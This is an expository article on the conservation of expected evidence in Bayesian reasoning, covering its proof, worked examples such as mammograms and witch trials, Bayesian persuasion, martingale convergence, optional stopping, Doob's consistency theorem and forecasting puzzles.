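# Conservation of Expected Evidence: Why a Bayesian's Expected Posterior Equals the Prior

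## The theorem for a single observation

Conservation of expected evidence is a result in probability theory about how a person can expect future evidence to change their beliefs. If their degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and they revise them in the standard Bayesian way, then their future confidence in a claim, averaged over everything the evidence might turn out to be, equals their present confidence. The evidence may still change their confidence, perhaps by a lot, but they cannot expect it to raise or lower their confidence on balance.

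Statisticians have long known this result as the law of total expectation. The name "conservation of expected evidence" comes from a 2007 essay of that title by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. When evidence arrives piece by piece, the same result implies that a person's successive degrees of belief form a martingale (a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value). Philosophers debate a closely related principle called the reflection principle. The simplest case has one claim and one observation.

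### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Let H be a hypothesis, such as that a woman has breast cancer, and let E be a piece of evidence, such as that her mammogram is positive. The prior, P(H), is her credence in H before she learns the result. The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬E is a negative result.

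The conditional probability of H given E is

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

which makes sense whenever P(E) is above zero. Of all the probability that falls on E being true, it is the share that falls on H being true as well. The likelihood, P(E|H), runs the other way: it is the probability of the evidence on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. The two can be very different numbers, and Bayes' theorem connects them:

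P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

All of these are credences at a single moment. Updating them requires a further rule, called conditionalization. Under this rule, someone who learns E and nothing more should adopt their old P(H|E) as their new credence in H, which is called the posterior.

The expectation of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays £100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an expectation of £10, although it never pays £10. Similarly, an expected posterior can be a value that no possible observation would produce.

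### The proof

The claim for a single yes-or-no observation is that the prior equals the expected posterior:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|¬E) × P(¬E)

The proof starts from the fact that if H is true, it is true either together with E or together with ¬E, and never both. So the two probabilities add:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) is P(H|E) × P(E), and P(H and ¬E) is P(H|¬E) × P(¬E). Substituting these into P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E) shows that the prior equals the expected posterior.

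Most evidence has more than two possible outcomes. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, such as the possible readings of a thermometer. H can be true in the company of E₁, or of E₂, and so on, and the same two steps give

P(H) = P(H|E₁) × P(E₁) + … + P(H|Eₙ) × P(Eₙ)

(leaving out any outcome with probability zero).

Textbooks have a more compact version. Let X be the outcome of the observation, whatever it turns out to be. Then P(H|X) is itself an uncertain quantity: it is the posterior that goes with the outcome that occurs. Write E[…] for expectation, and the sum above becomes

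E[P(H|X)] = P(H)

The theorem is a special case of the law of total expectation. Under that law, the average of the conditional averages, weighted by their probabilities, equals the overall average: E[E[Y|X]] = E[Y] for any quantity Y that has an expectation. Let Y be 1 if H is true and 0 if it is not. The expectation of Y is then 1 × P(H) + 0 × P(¬H) = P(H), and for the same reason its expectation given a particular outcome of X is the probability of H given that outcome. Substituting both into the law gives the theorem. The theorem also holds for observations that vary continuously, such as an exact weight, with an integral in place of the sum.

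The proof uses only the rules of probability. Conditionalization is needed only to interpret P(H|E) as the credence a person will have after learning E. If a person plans to respond to evidence in some other way, their expected future credence may not equal their prior.

### A medical test

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, use a mammogram to show how Bayes' theorem applies to a test result. In their example 1% of women have breast cancer, the test gives a positive result for 90% of those who have it, and it also gives a positive result for 9% of those who do not. They recommend counting people instead of multiplying percentages. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of these test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 89 test positive. So 98 women get a positive result and only 9 of them are ill, about 9.2%. The other 902 get a negative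 result and one of them is ill, about 0.11%. (The advice to count has some data behind it: before any training, about a third of the 577 medical students in their study solved a problem stated in conditional probabilities, and 68% solved one stated in counts.)

A woman who knows these figures, and nothing else that bears on her case, has a prior of 1%. Before the result arrives, her position is this:

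| Result | Probability | Credence in cancer afterwards | Change in percentage points | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 9.81% | 9.17% | +8.17 | +0.80 |
| Negative | 90.19% | 0.11% | −0.89 | −0.80 |

The last column sums to zero, so the expected posterior is still 1%. This is because sorting the 1,000 women into groups of 98 and 902 does not change the number who have cancer, which remains 9 + 1 = 10.

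A negative result is about nine times as probable as a positive one, so it changes her credence about a ninth as much. Yudkowsky states the general point as "an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence" for every expectation of evidence, where "equal" refers to the product of probability and size. Someone already confident in a theory expects its predictions to succeed, and each success can raise their credence only a little because it has little room left to rise. A failure is improbable, so it must lower their credence by much more.

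People should revise a credence before seeing new evidence only if they expect the evidence to change it *on average*. The woman waiting for her mammogram can be 90% sure that her credence in cancer is about to fall, but she would be wrong to lower it in advance. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where many of Yudkowsky's essays appear, advises anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to update now. This is bad advice unless it refers to the average change.

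The same distinction matters for anyone seeking reassurance. Yudkowsky holds that a true Bayesian cannot seek evidence to confirm a theory, only to test it. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers a person who wants to believe that they are popular and investigates in a way they expect to yield mostly favourable evidence. He argues that such intentionally biased inquiry is impossible. A person can still choose a test that will *probably* give the result they want, as the mammogram does for a woman who hopes to be healthy. But the more likely the good news is, the less it raises her confidence compared with how much bad news would lower it.

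Two conditions on the average are easy to overlook. First, it must use the agent's own probabilities from before the observation. A radiologist who has already seen the scan would calculate a different average for an agent who hasn't. Second, the average must concern one fixed proposition. Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.5 in the guilt of each of two suspects, and knows that a fingerprint will raise her credence to 0.9 for one and lower it to 0.1 for the other. Her credence in the guilt of *whichever suspect the print favours* is certain to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. This is consistent with the theorem because that description picks out a different person depending on the print, and the expected posterior for each named suspect is still 0.5.

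### Evidence that counts both ways

Yudkowsky's main example is a set of witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who heard the confessions of condemned women, anonymously published *Cautio Criminalis*, an attack on the courts, in 1631. The excerpts that appear as *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting* follow an imaginary defendant named Gaia through the procedure. If Gaia has led an immoral life, the judges count that as strong evidence against her. If she has led a good one, they count that against her too, because they believe witches try to appear especially virtuous. If she is afraid in prison, they take it as a sign of a guilty conscience, and if she is calm, they say that witches habitually boast of their innocence. Spee describes the same reasoning about people who hear that someone has denounced them. Fleeing is treated as proof of guilt, and staying as proof that the devil is holding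 them in place.

To put numbers on the first of these, suppose a judge has a credence of 20% that Gaia is a witch, and would raise it to 30% on hearing that she has led a wicked life and to 25% on hearing that she has led a good one. Whatever probabilities he gives to the two reports, his expected posterior lies between 25% and 30%, so it cannot equal his 20% prior. Either 20% was never his credence, or he is not conditionalizing. If a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life must be evidence against it.

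Both extremes can incriminate her only if there is a third possibility. A judge could coherently treat both unusual wickedness and unusual virtue as signs of witchcraft, provided that an ordinary life would lower his credence. Spee's judges left no outcome that could lower it. When they later interrogated Gaia, they treated even a thorough refutation of the charges as new evidence against her, because they said only a witch would be so eloquent.

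Each of these inferences sounds half-reasonable on its own, and an observer at any single trial sees only one of them. Yudkowsky points out that Spee could see the whole pattern because he had met so many of the accused. Yudkowsky says this is also why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment, because doing so commits them to how they would have interpreted the result that did not occur.

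### Absence of evidence

In probability theory, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the old maxim. If seeing E would raise the credence in H, and E is neither certain nor impossible, then failing to see E must lower it. By the theorem, the prior is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|¬E), so it lies between them. If P(H|E) is above the prior, P(H|¬E) must be below it.

How far it falls is another matter. Rearranging the theorem gives

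P(H) − P(H|¬E) = [P(E) / P(¬E)] × [P(H|E) − P(H)]

When E was improbable, the first factor is tiny and so is the drop. For example, suppose a hypothesis about an extinct animal has a prior of 0.5, and the probability of finding a fossil is 1% if the hypothesis is true and zero if it is false. One fossil would settle the question, but finding none lowers the credence only from 0.5 to about 0.4975. If the probability of finding a fossil had been 99% under the hypothesis, finding none would have lowered the credence to about 0.01. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, uses the fossil record to make this point against people who make much of its gaps, and adds that absence of proof is not proof of absence.

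Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts when finding evidence was highly expected. He argues that scientists who study the deep past regularly appeal to absence, though they seldom have a high expectation of finding anything. He considers these appeals worthwhile because they prompt researchers to investigate related auxiliary hypotheses. The dispute seems to be about when a small shift deserves a place in a scientific argument, not about the direction of the shift.

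The direction of the update depends on which hypothesis is in question, and this complicates Yudkowsky's own example. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that a fifth column was biding its time. Yudkowsky replies that a quiet period is more probable if there is no fifth column than if there is one, so the quiet should have lowered Warren's credence in a fifth column. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that there were at least three hypotheses: no saboteurs, unorganised saboteurs, and a disciplined organisation able to wait.

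Suppose, for illustration, that these have priors of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and that the probability of a quiet period is 1, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Then a quiet period raises the credence in the disciplined organisation from 0.3 to about 0.49, much as Warren reasoned, but lowers the credence that there are saboteurs of any kind from 0.9 to about 0.82. An act of sabotage would have cut the credence in the disciplined organisation to about 0.07. So the theorem alone does not refute Warren, but his argument requires that actual sabotage would have counted against the organised fifth column he feared, and it is hard to imagine him accepting that.

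### The converse

So far the reasoning has gone from conditionalization to the average. It also works in reverse: given any set of posteriors whose weighted average is the prior, there is some possible evidence that would produce exactly those posteriors. The philosopher Simon Huttegger proves a precise version. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, starts with a finite set of possible worlds, a prior P over them, and a list of possible posteriors P₁, …, Pₙ. He shows that the move from P to the list can be represented as conditioning on a partition if and only if there are weights B₁, …, Bₙ, none negative and summing to 1, such that for every world ω

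P(ω) = B₁P₁(ω) + … + BₙPₙ(ω)

The "only if" half is the theorem already proved. For the "if" half, Huttegger constructs the evidence. Picture a face-down card with one of the numbers 1 to n on it. Split each world ω into n versions, one for each number the card might carry, and give the version of ω with card i the probability

Q(ω, i) = Bᵢ × Pᵢ(ω)

Three sums finish the proof.

- Add over the cards, and each world gets back its old probability P(ω), so bringing in the card has not disturbed the prior.
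- Add over the worlds instead, and card i has probability Bᵢ, because the probabilities in Pᵢ sum to 1.
- Now turn the card over. The probability of ω given card i is Bᵢ × Pᵢ(ω) divided by Bᵢ, which is Pᵢ(ω), the posterior that was wanted. (A card with weight zero never turns up.)

The card need not correspond to anything the agent could put into words. Someone who glances at a chair in a dim room may change their credences about its colour without being able to state exactly what they learned. Huttegger's construction places the missing statement in an enlarged space of possibilities, and he grants that it may be a mathematical artefact. He therefore treats the averaging condition as necessary for rational learning but does not claim it is sufficient.

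The condition constrains the whole list of possible posteriors but places almost no constraint on any one of them alone. Huttegger builds on a 1982 theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, which implies that when there are finitely many worlds, a single shift can be represented as conditioning if it gives no probability to a world that had none before. A large change of mind therefore doesn't prove irrationality. To show that Spee's judges violated the condition, an observer has to know what they would have concluded from the other answer.

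The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow apply the converse in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). They imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both begin with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her credence reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order), but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

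The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals the truth. The prosecutor can do better by aiming for two posteriors, 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Their average is 0.3, so by the converse some investigation must produce them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's construction, the probability of a result in a given state is the posterior for that state after the result, times the probability of the result, divided by the prior for the state. Here, the investigation must give an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Of 1,000 defendants, all 300 guilty and 300 of the 700 innocent get that result. The judge convicts all 600, knowing that half of them are innocent. She is right in 700 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

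The prosecutor has not fooled the judge. Her credence in guilt is 0.3 before the investigation and averages 0.3 after it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible", and they show that it is the only restriction that Bayesian rationality places on the sender. (They credit others with noticing earlier that updating fixes only the average, and name Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games as among the closest to their own.) The prosecutor can choose how far the posteriors spread and where they fall. He benefits from this choice because the judge convicts once her credence reaches 0.5, and he gains nothing from raising it further. The fixed average still limits the conviction rate to 60%, since a higher rate, with a posterior of at least 0.5 for each conviction, would push the average above 0.3.

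## A sequence of posteriors as a martingale

Evidence usually arrives in pieces, and a person who updates after each piece has a series of credences. The theorem for one observation holds at every step, and combining the steps gives limits on how much the credence can fluctuate and where it can end up.

### Filtrations and the tower property

A filtration is a sequence of bodies of information, one for each time, each including everything in the one before. F₀ is what an agent knows at the start, F₁ is what she knows after the first observation, and so on. At time t, her information divides the possibilities into cells. She knows which cell contains the true possibility, but cannot tell apart the possibilities inside that cell. A new observation can split a cell into smaller ones but never merges cells.

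A sequence of uncertain quantities M₀, M₁, M₂, … is a martingale with respect to this filtration if the agent knows Mₜ at time t, each Mₜ has a finite expectation, and

E[Mₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = Mₜ

The usual example of a martingale is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, his expected fortune after the next round equals his current fortune.

Let pₜ = P(H|Fₜ) be the agent's posterior at time t. These posteriors form a martingale because of the tower property, E[E[Y|Fₜ₊₁] | Fₜ] = E[Y|Fₜ]. Averaging over finer information and then over coarser information gives the coarser average. For posteriors, this is the one-observation theorem applied inside a single cell C. However the next observation splits C, her new posteriors average to P(H|C), the posterior she already has. So E[pₜ₊₁|Fₜ] = pₜ, and applying the tower property repeatedly shows that her expected credence at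 any later time, even after a thousand more observations, equals her current credence.

### Two tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with chance 3/4 if H is true and 1/4 if H is false, and the agent's prior is 1/2. Each heads triples her odds on H and each tails divides them by three. After two tosses she is in one of these positions:

| Tosses | Probability | Posterior after one toss | Posterior after two |
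|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 5/16 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Heads, tails | 3/16 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Tails, heads | 3/16 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tails, tails | 5/16 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Before the first toss, the expected posterior after two tosses is 5/16 × 0.9 + 6/16 × 0.5 + 5/16 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is the prior.

The martingale property also has to hold after every toss. After one heads her credence is 0.75, and her probability for another heads is 0.75 × 3/4 + 0.25 × 1/4 = 5/8. Although heads is now more likely than tails, it would raise her credence by only 0.15, to 0.9, while tails would lower it by 0.25, to 0.5. Her expected credence after the next toss is therefore 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as her current credence.

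### Movement and uncertainty

Successive changes in the posterior are uncorrelated. The agent knows the first change before the second occurs, so the second has an expected value of zero whatever the first was. The product of the two changes therefore also has an expected value of zero. The changes need not be independent, since the possible sizes of each depend on the agent's credence at the time.

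Because the posteriors at two successive times have the same expectation, and the cross term drops out, the expected squared change is

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²] = E[pₜ(1 − pₜ)] − E[pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)]

The quantity p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a credence p. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when the agent is certain either way. Because the credences form a martingale, the expected squared movement of a credence equals the expected fall in its uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives the same equality over any stretch of time.

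The uncertainty about the coin starts at 0.25. The first toss moves the credence up or down by 0.25, a squared movement of 0.0625, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount, to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The expected squared movement on the second toss is 5/8 × 0.15² + 3/8 × 0.25² = 0.0375, and the expected uncertainty again falls by the same amount, to 0.15.

The equality holds on average, but individual runs can depart from it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use this coin as an example. Two heads give a total squared movement of 0.085 and reduce the uncertainty by 0.16. One head and one tail give more movement, 0.125, but leave the agent as uncertain as when she began. If the evidence will eventually settle the question, the expected total movement must equal the initial uncertainty. For a prior of 0.5, that is 0.25, whether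 the evidence arrives all at once or gradually. Augenblick and Rabin turn this into a statistical test of whether people update rationally.

This limit depends on squaring the changes, because the sum of the absolute changes can grow without bound if the credence takes enough tiny steps. Other pairs of measures also work. For instance, the expected fall in Shannon entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory) equals the expected sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between successive credences.

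### The value of free evidence

An agent who expects no net shift in her credence still has reason to gather evidence, because she expects to become less uncertain and can then act differently depending on what she finds.

Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins £10 if H is true and loses £20 if it is false. At a credence of 0.5 the bet has an expected value of −£5, so she declines and gets nothing. If she can toss the coin once before deciding, she will accept after heads, when the bet is worth 0.75 × £10 − 0.25 × £20 = £2.50, and decline after tails. The toss is therefore worth £1.25 to her in advance. Two tosses are worth about £2.19, because she has a 5/16 chance of reaching a credence of 0.9, where the bet is worth £7, and will decline otherwise.

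I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note in 1967. An agent who can make a free observation before choosing has an expected utility at least as high as if she chose at once, and strictly higher unless a single act would be best whatever she observed. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof. An agent who waits can pick the best act for each result and then average over the results, whereas one who chooses at once must pick a single act and take its average over all of them. Waiting is at least as good in expectation because an average of maxima is never below the maximum of the averages.

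The martingale property gives a second proof. The expected utility of any one act is a linear function of the credence p. The value of having a choice, V(p), is the highest of these lines at each p, so V is convex. Jensen's inequality therefore gives E[V(p₁)] ≥ V(E[p₁]). Since the expected posterior E[p₁] equals the prior p₀, E[V(p₁)] ≥ V(p₀).

The fall in p(1 − p) is one case of this. Suppose the agent has to announce a number q, and her penalty is (q − 1)² if H is true and q² if it is false. She minimizes her expected penalty by announcing her credence p, which makes the expected penalty p(1 − p). Seeing the first toss before she announces q therefore lowers her expected penalty by 0.0625.

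Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. As Torsell documents, Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved a version in 1954.

The theorem covers only evidence that is free in a strict sense. Gathering the evidence must not spoil what the agent is examining. Skyrms illustrates this condition in *The Value of Knowledge* with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he has already lit it to check. The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best act.

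Good's theorem also depends on the theory of choice. It fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news of having performed it would be. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. An evidential theorist would refuse a free look inside the box, because after looking he would take the $1,000 as well, whatever he saw, and the fact that he will do so is evidence that the box is empty. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds in causal decision theory, which values an act by what it causes.

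### Choosing when to stop

A researcher who wants to believe H might hope to raise her expected posterior by collecting data until the results favor H.

A stopping time is a rule that tells the researcher when to stop using only what she has observed so far. "Stop when the posterior first reaches 0.9" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the next tails" is not. By the optional stopping theorem, no such rule can raise her expected posterior. Suppose first that she has to stop by some deadline, and that her credence stays fixed once she stops. Each change in her credence has an expectation of zero before she stops and is zero afterwards. She always knows whether she has stopped, so this sequence of credences is a martingale, and its expected final value is her prior.

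The theorem can fail for some martingales without a deadline. A gambler who bets £1 at a time on a fair coin and quits when he is £1 ahead will eventually succeed with probability 1, but there is no limit to the debt he may run up first. A credence always stays between 0 and 1, so the theorem holds for posteriors even without a deadline, provided that probabilities are countably additive (they add up correctly over infinitely many exclusive possibilities). If the researcher never stops, her final credence is the limit that her posteriors approach.

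Suppose she tosses the coin until her posterior reaches 0.9, which happens when heads lead tails by two. If H is true, she is sure to get there. If she never gets there, H is false and her credence sinks towards 0. Her final credence is therefore 0.9 or 0, and since it must average 0.5, her probability of reaching 0.9 is 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9. With only two tosses, it would have been 5/16. Continuing to toss makes the result she wanted more likely, but in all the other cases she ends up nearly certain that H is false. The prosecutor in the earlier example got his extra convictions in the same way.

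Her posterior of 0.9 is justified when she reaches it. H is true in half of all cases, and she succeeds in every one of those. Her overall success rate is 5/9, so H is true in (1/2) / (5/9) = 90% of her successes.

### Large swings

Optional stopping also limits how often a doubtful claim can come to look almost certain. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 in H and stops updating if her credence ever reaches 0.9. Let x be the probability that it does. Her final credence is at least 0.9 with probability x, and at least 0 otherwise, so its expectation is at least 0.9x. But its expectation is 0.1, so x is at most 1/9. More generally, a martingale that never goes below zero and starts at m has a probability of at most m/c of ever reaching c, a result known as Doob's maximal inequality.

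This 1/9 is the agent's own probability, and it includes the cases where H is true and her credence ought to rise. If H is false, the bound is much tighter, because the posterior odds are then a martingale too. Each observation multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio P(x|H) / P(x|¬H). If H is false, the outcome x has probability P(x|¬H), so the expected multiplier is the sum of P(x|H) over the outcomes possible under ¬H. This sum is 1 unless H allows outcomes that ¬H rules out, in which case it is less than 1 and the bound still holds. With the coin, the odds triple with probability 1/4 and fall to a third with probability 3/4, and 3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1. A credence of 10% means odds of 1/9, and 90% means odds of 9, so the probability of ever rising from 10% to 90% is at most (1/9) / 9 = 1/81.

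The coin reaches both bounds exactly, because its posteriors land on 0.9 without jumping past it. Suppose 90 separate coins have each just landed tails twice, leaving the agent at 10% for each. She should expect H to be true of 9 coins, and all 9 will reach 90% if she tosses them for long enough. She should also expect one of the other 81 to reach 90%, for a total of 10 out of 90, or 1/9.

### Why posteriors settle down

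Once a credence in H has climbed from 10% to 90%, the probability that it ever falls back to 10% is at most 1/9, because the credence in ¬H is also a martingale. Each further swing multiplies this bound by 1/9, so the probability of ten such swings is less than one in three billion, and the probability of infinitely many is zero.

The same argument works for any two levels a and b with a below b, because each climb from a to b has a probability of at most a/b. The probability of infinitely many climbs is therefore zero. A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that doesn't converge must cross between some pair of fractions infinitely often. There are only countably many such pairs, so the posteriors converge with probability 1. This is the martingale convergence theorem for credences.

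The limit is P(H | all the evidence), which need not be 0 or 1. If the coin were fair whether or not H was true, the agent's credence would stay at 0.5 and so converge to 0.5. The credence is sure to converge to the truth only if all the evidence together settles whether H is true.

### Doob's consistency theorem

Doob gave suitable conditions in 1949, with barely a sketch of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The unknown is now a parameter θ, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, and the agent has a prior over its possible values. The data are independent draws from a single distribution P_θ. The model must be identifiable, meaning that different values of θ give different distributions. There are also technical conditions, which ordinary models meet. Under these conditions, if the true θ is drawn from the prior, then with probability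 1 the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the true value.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any quantity g(θ) with a finite expectation. Its posterior expectations, E[g(θ) | X₁, …, Xₙ], form a martingale, and by martingale convergence they approach E[g(θ) | all the data].
2. The infinite run of data reveals θ. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of any event approaches its true probability. Countably many events are enough to fix P_θ, and by identifiability P_θ fixes θ. Most of Miller's work goes into showing that this recovery of θ from the data is a measurable function, without which the conditional expectation could not be handled in this way.
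3. Given all the data, then, g(θ) is no longer uncertain, and the limit in step 1 is g(θ) itself.
4. Let g(θ) be 1 if θ lies in a given region and 0 otherwise. The posterior probability of the region then approaches 1 if the true value is inside it. Doing this for a countable collection of ever smaller regions shows that the posterior concentrates on the truth.

For the two-hypothesis coin, the frequency of heads approaches 3/4 or 1/4, so the agent's credence in H approaches 1 or 0, respectively. The draws need to come from the same distribution. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example with independent but not identically distributed data where a theorem of Doob's type fails. This could happen with the coin if its bias faded fast enough from toss to toss. Even infinitely many tosses would then provide only a limited amount of evidence, and the agent would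 never become certain.

### "Probability 1" according to whom?

Doob's theorem guarantees consistency only for a set of parameter values to which the prior gives probability 1. Someone who puts all of her prior on a single value θ* satisfies the theorem, but her posterior will be wrong forever if the truth is anything else. This weakens an attractive answer to the complaint that Bayesian priors are arbitrary, which is that posteriors converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) calls that answer a familiar defence of subjective Bayesianism.

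Miller replies that this misses the point, because a well-chosen prior makes the set of θ where consistency is guaranteed very large. If θ ranges over a finite-dimensional space, or a countable collection of such spaces, a prior can have positive density everywhere, and consistency can then fail only on a set of zero volume. He grants that the theorem still doesn't guarantee consistency at any particular value of θ, and that it is less useful when θ is infinite-dimensional.

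Consistency can fail severely in infinite-dimensional models. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe a die with infinitely many faces whose probabilities are all unknown. In 1963, Freedman had constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior converges with probability 1 to a different distribution. This cannot happen in reasonably smooth finite-dimensional models. For the infinite die, the posterior converges to the true distribution only for a topologically negligible set of pairs of prior and true distribution.

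According to Diaconis and Freedman, Bayesians usually respond that nobody would ever use such a prior. So they also analyse priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one case, the task is to find the centre of a symmetric distribution of measurement errors whose shape is unknown. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate swings forever between two wrong values, while the ordinary mean or median of the data converges on the right one. This does not contradict martingale convergence, because the estimate swings forever only on sequences of data to which the agent's prior gave probability zero.

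Later statisticians looked for guarantees at specific parameter values. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) credits Lorraine Schwartz with the central result, from 1965. Her theorem ensures consistency at a given true distribution if two conditions hold. The first is that the prior gives positive probability to the distributions close to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a stricter sense of closeness than the one Freedman's prior satisfied. The second is that statistical tests can reliably tell the true distribution apart from more distant ones.

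Diaconis and Freedman accept that a statistician who has a sharp prior should use it, and may ignore failures on a set to which it gives probability zero. They worry that most people have only a rough opinion, and pick a prior that fits it and is easy to calculate with. This does little harm when there are few parameters, because the data soon outweigh the details of the prior. But when there are very many, details that nobody thought about can outweigh any amount of data.

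## Predictable trends in belief, and how the property is tested

As the mammogram example showed, a person can be nearly sure which way their credence will move next, because the theorem fixes only the mean of their future credence. When a question has a deadline, the likely direction can stay the same month after month. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a minister has a 5% chance of resigning in any given month, and ten months remain before a deadline. Her credence that he will resign in time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With probability 95% the next month passes without a resignation, and her credence falls to 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37.0%. With probability 5% he resigns, and it rises to 100%. The rise would be 19 times as large as the fall but is only one nineteenth as probable, so her expected credence is 0.95 × 0.3698 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.401, the same as her present credence.

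If the minister stays, her credence that he will resign falls every month until it reaches zero. She gives this run of ten falls a probability of about 60%. She would still be wrong to lower her credence to zero now, because he resigns in the other 40% of cases.

### Steady trends

Yudkowsky once wrote on Facebook that a slightly better Bayesian spends life watching other people update slowly in predictable directions, while the Bayesian's own beliefs follow a "random epistemic walk". He wondered whether the forecasting site Metaculus would do better if it forecast its own future forecasts.

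Gregory Lewis objects that rational forecasts often show steady trends. Skewed changes can keep a forecast's mean fixed, just as a symmetric random walk does by making a rise and an equally large fall equally likely. Lewis gives the example of someone who thought in January 2022 that Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election. Good news for Macron might raise this to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. For the mean to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. If Macron goes on to win, the record of forecasts will probably show a fairly steady climb.

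In Lewis's summary, a person's current credence governs the bias in their future updates. This is true of the final move to 0 or 1, since someone at 60% expects to end at 1 more often than at 0. It need not be true of the next step, whose likely direction depends on what kind of evidence is due. With 32 months left, the forecaster's credence that the minister will resign is 80.6%, but she is 95% sure that it will be lower in a month.

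Trends can also make a bad forecaster look prescient. In another of Lewis's examples, a crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, a rival forecaster gives each 99%, and nine happen. On those nine, the crowd eventually moves towards the rival, but the rival has the larger mean squared error over all ten, 0.098 against the crowd's 0.090.

One commenter accepts Lewis's argument but defends part of Yudkowsky's. Forecasters who react sluggishly to news produce steady trends more often than Bayesians do, so a steady trend is some evidence of sluggishness. The commenter guesses a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1, and admits to making the number up. That ratio would move someone from even odds on sluggishness to only 2 to 1. A record of many questions would be more informative. After several falls in a row, a Bayesian's next change should still average zero if the average includes the rare large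 jumps, while a sluggish forecaster's next change would on average be another fall.

### The Cable Guy

In 2005 the philosopher Alan Hájek published a puzzle in which a change of mind seems certain. A cable installer will come between 8 am and 4 pm, with every moment equally likely, and a customer must bet £10 at even odds on the morning or the afternoon. Her credence in each is 1/2. But some time will pass before he comes, and during it she will think the afternoon more likely. If she bets on the morning, she is certain to wish at some point that she had bet on the afternoon. Hájek considers a principle that forbids choosing an option when one is certain that a rational future self will prefer the other, unless both options have this defect. The principle tells her to bet on the afternoon, although her credences favour neither.

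The theorem holds at any fixed time. At 9 am, for example, the probability that she is still waiting is 7/8. In that case, four of the seven remaining hours are in the afternoon, so her credence in an afternoon arrival is 4/7. With probability 1/8 he has already come, and her credence is 0. Her expected credence is therefore 7/8 × 4/7 = 1/2, which equals her prior. Her expected regrets also balance. If she bet on the morning and is still waiting at 9, her bet is worth £2.86 less than a bet on the afternoon. If he has come, it is worth £20 more. Weighted by their probabilities, both differences are £2.50.

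Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, agree with Hájek that the Avoid Certain Frustration principle is false. They point out that the bettor is not certain to feel regret at any particular time, because however early the time, the cable guy may come before it. The deeper problem, they argue, is that she is not certain of any particular amount of regret.

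This also explains why the puzzle does not contradict the theorem. By the optional stopping argument, her probability of ever reaching a credence c in the afternoon is at most 0.5/c. The bound is 7/8 for a credence of 4/7, and about 99.8% for a credence of 0.501. She can be certain only that her credence will exceed 1/2 by some amount, however small. She also cannot follow a rule of stopping as soon as it exceeds 1/2, because there is no first moment after 8 am.

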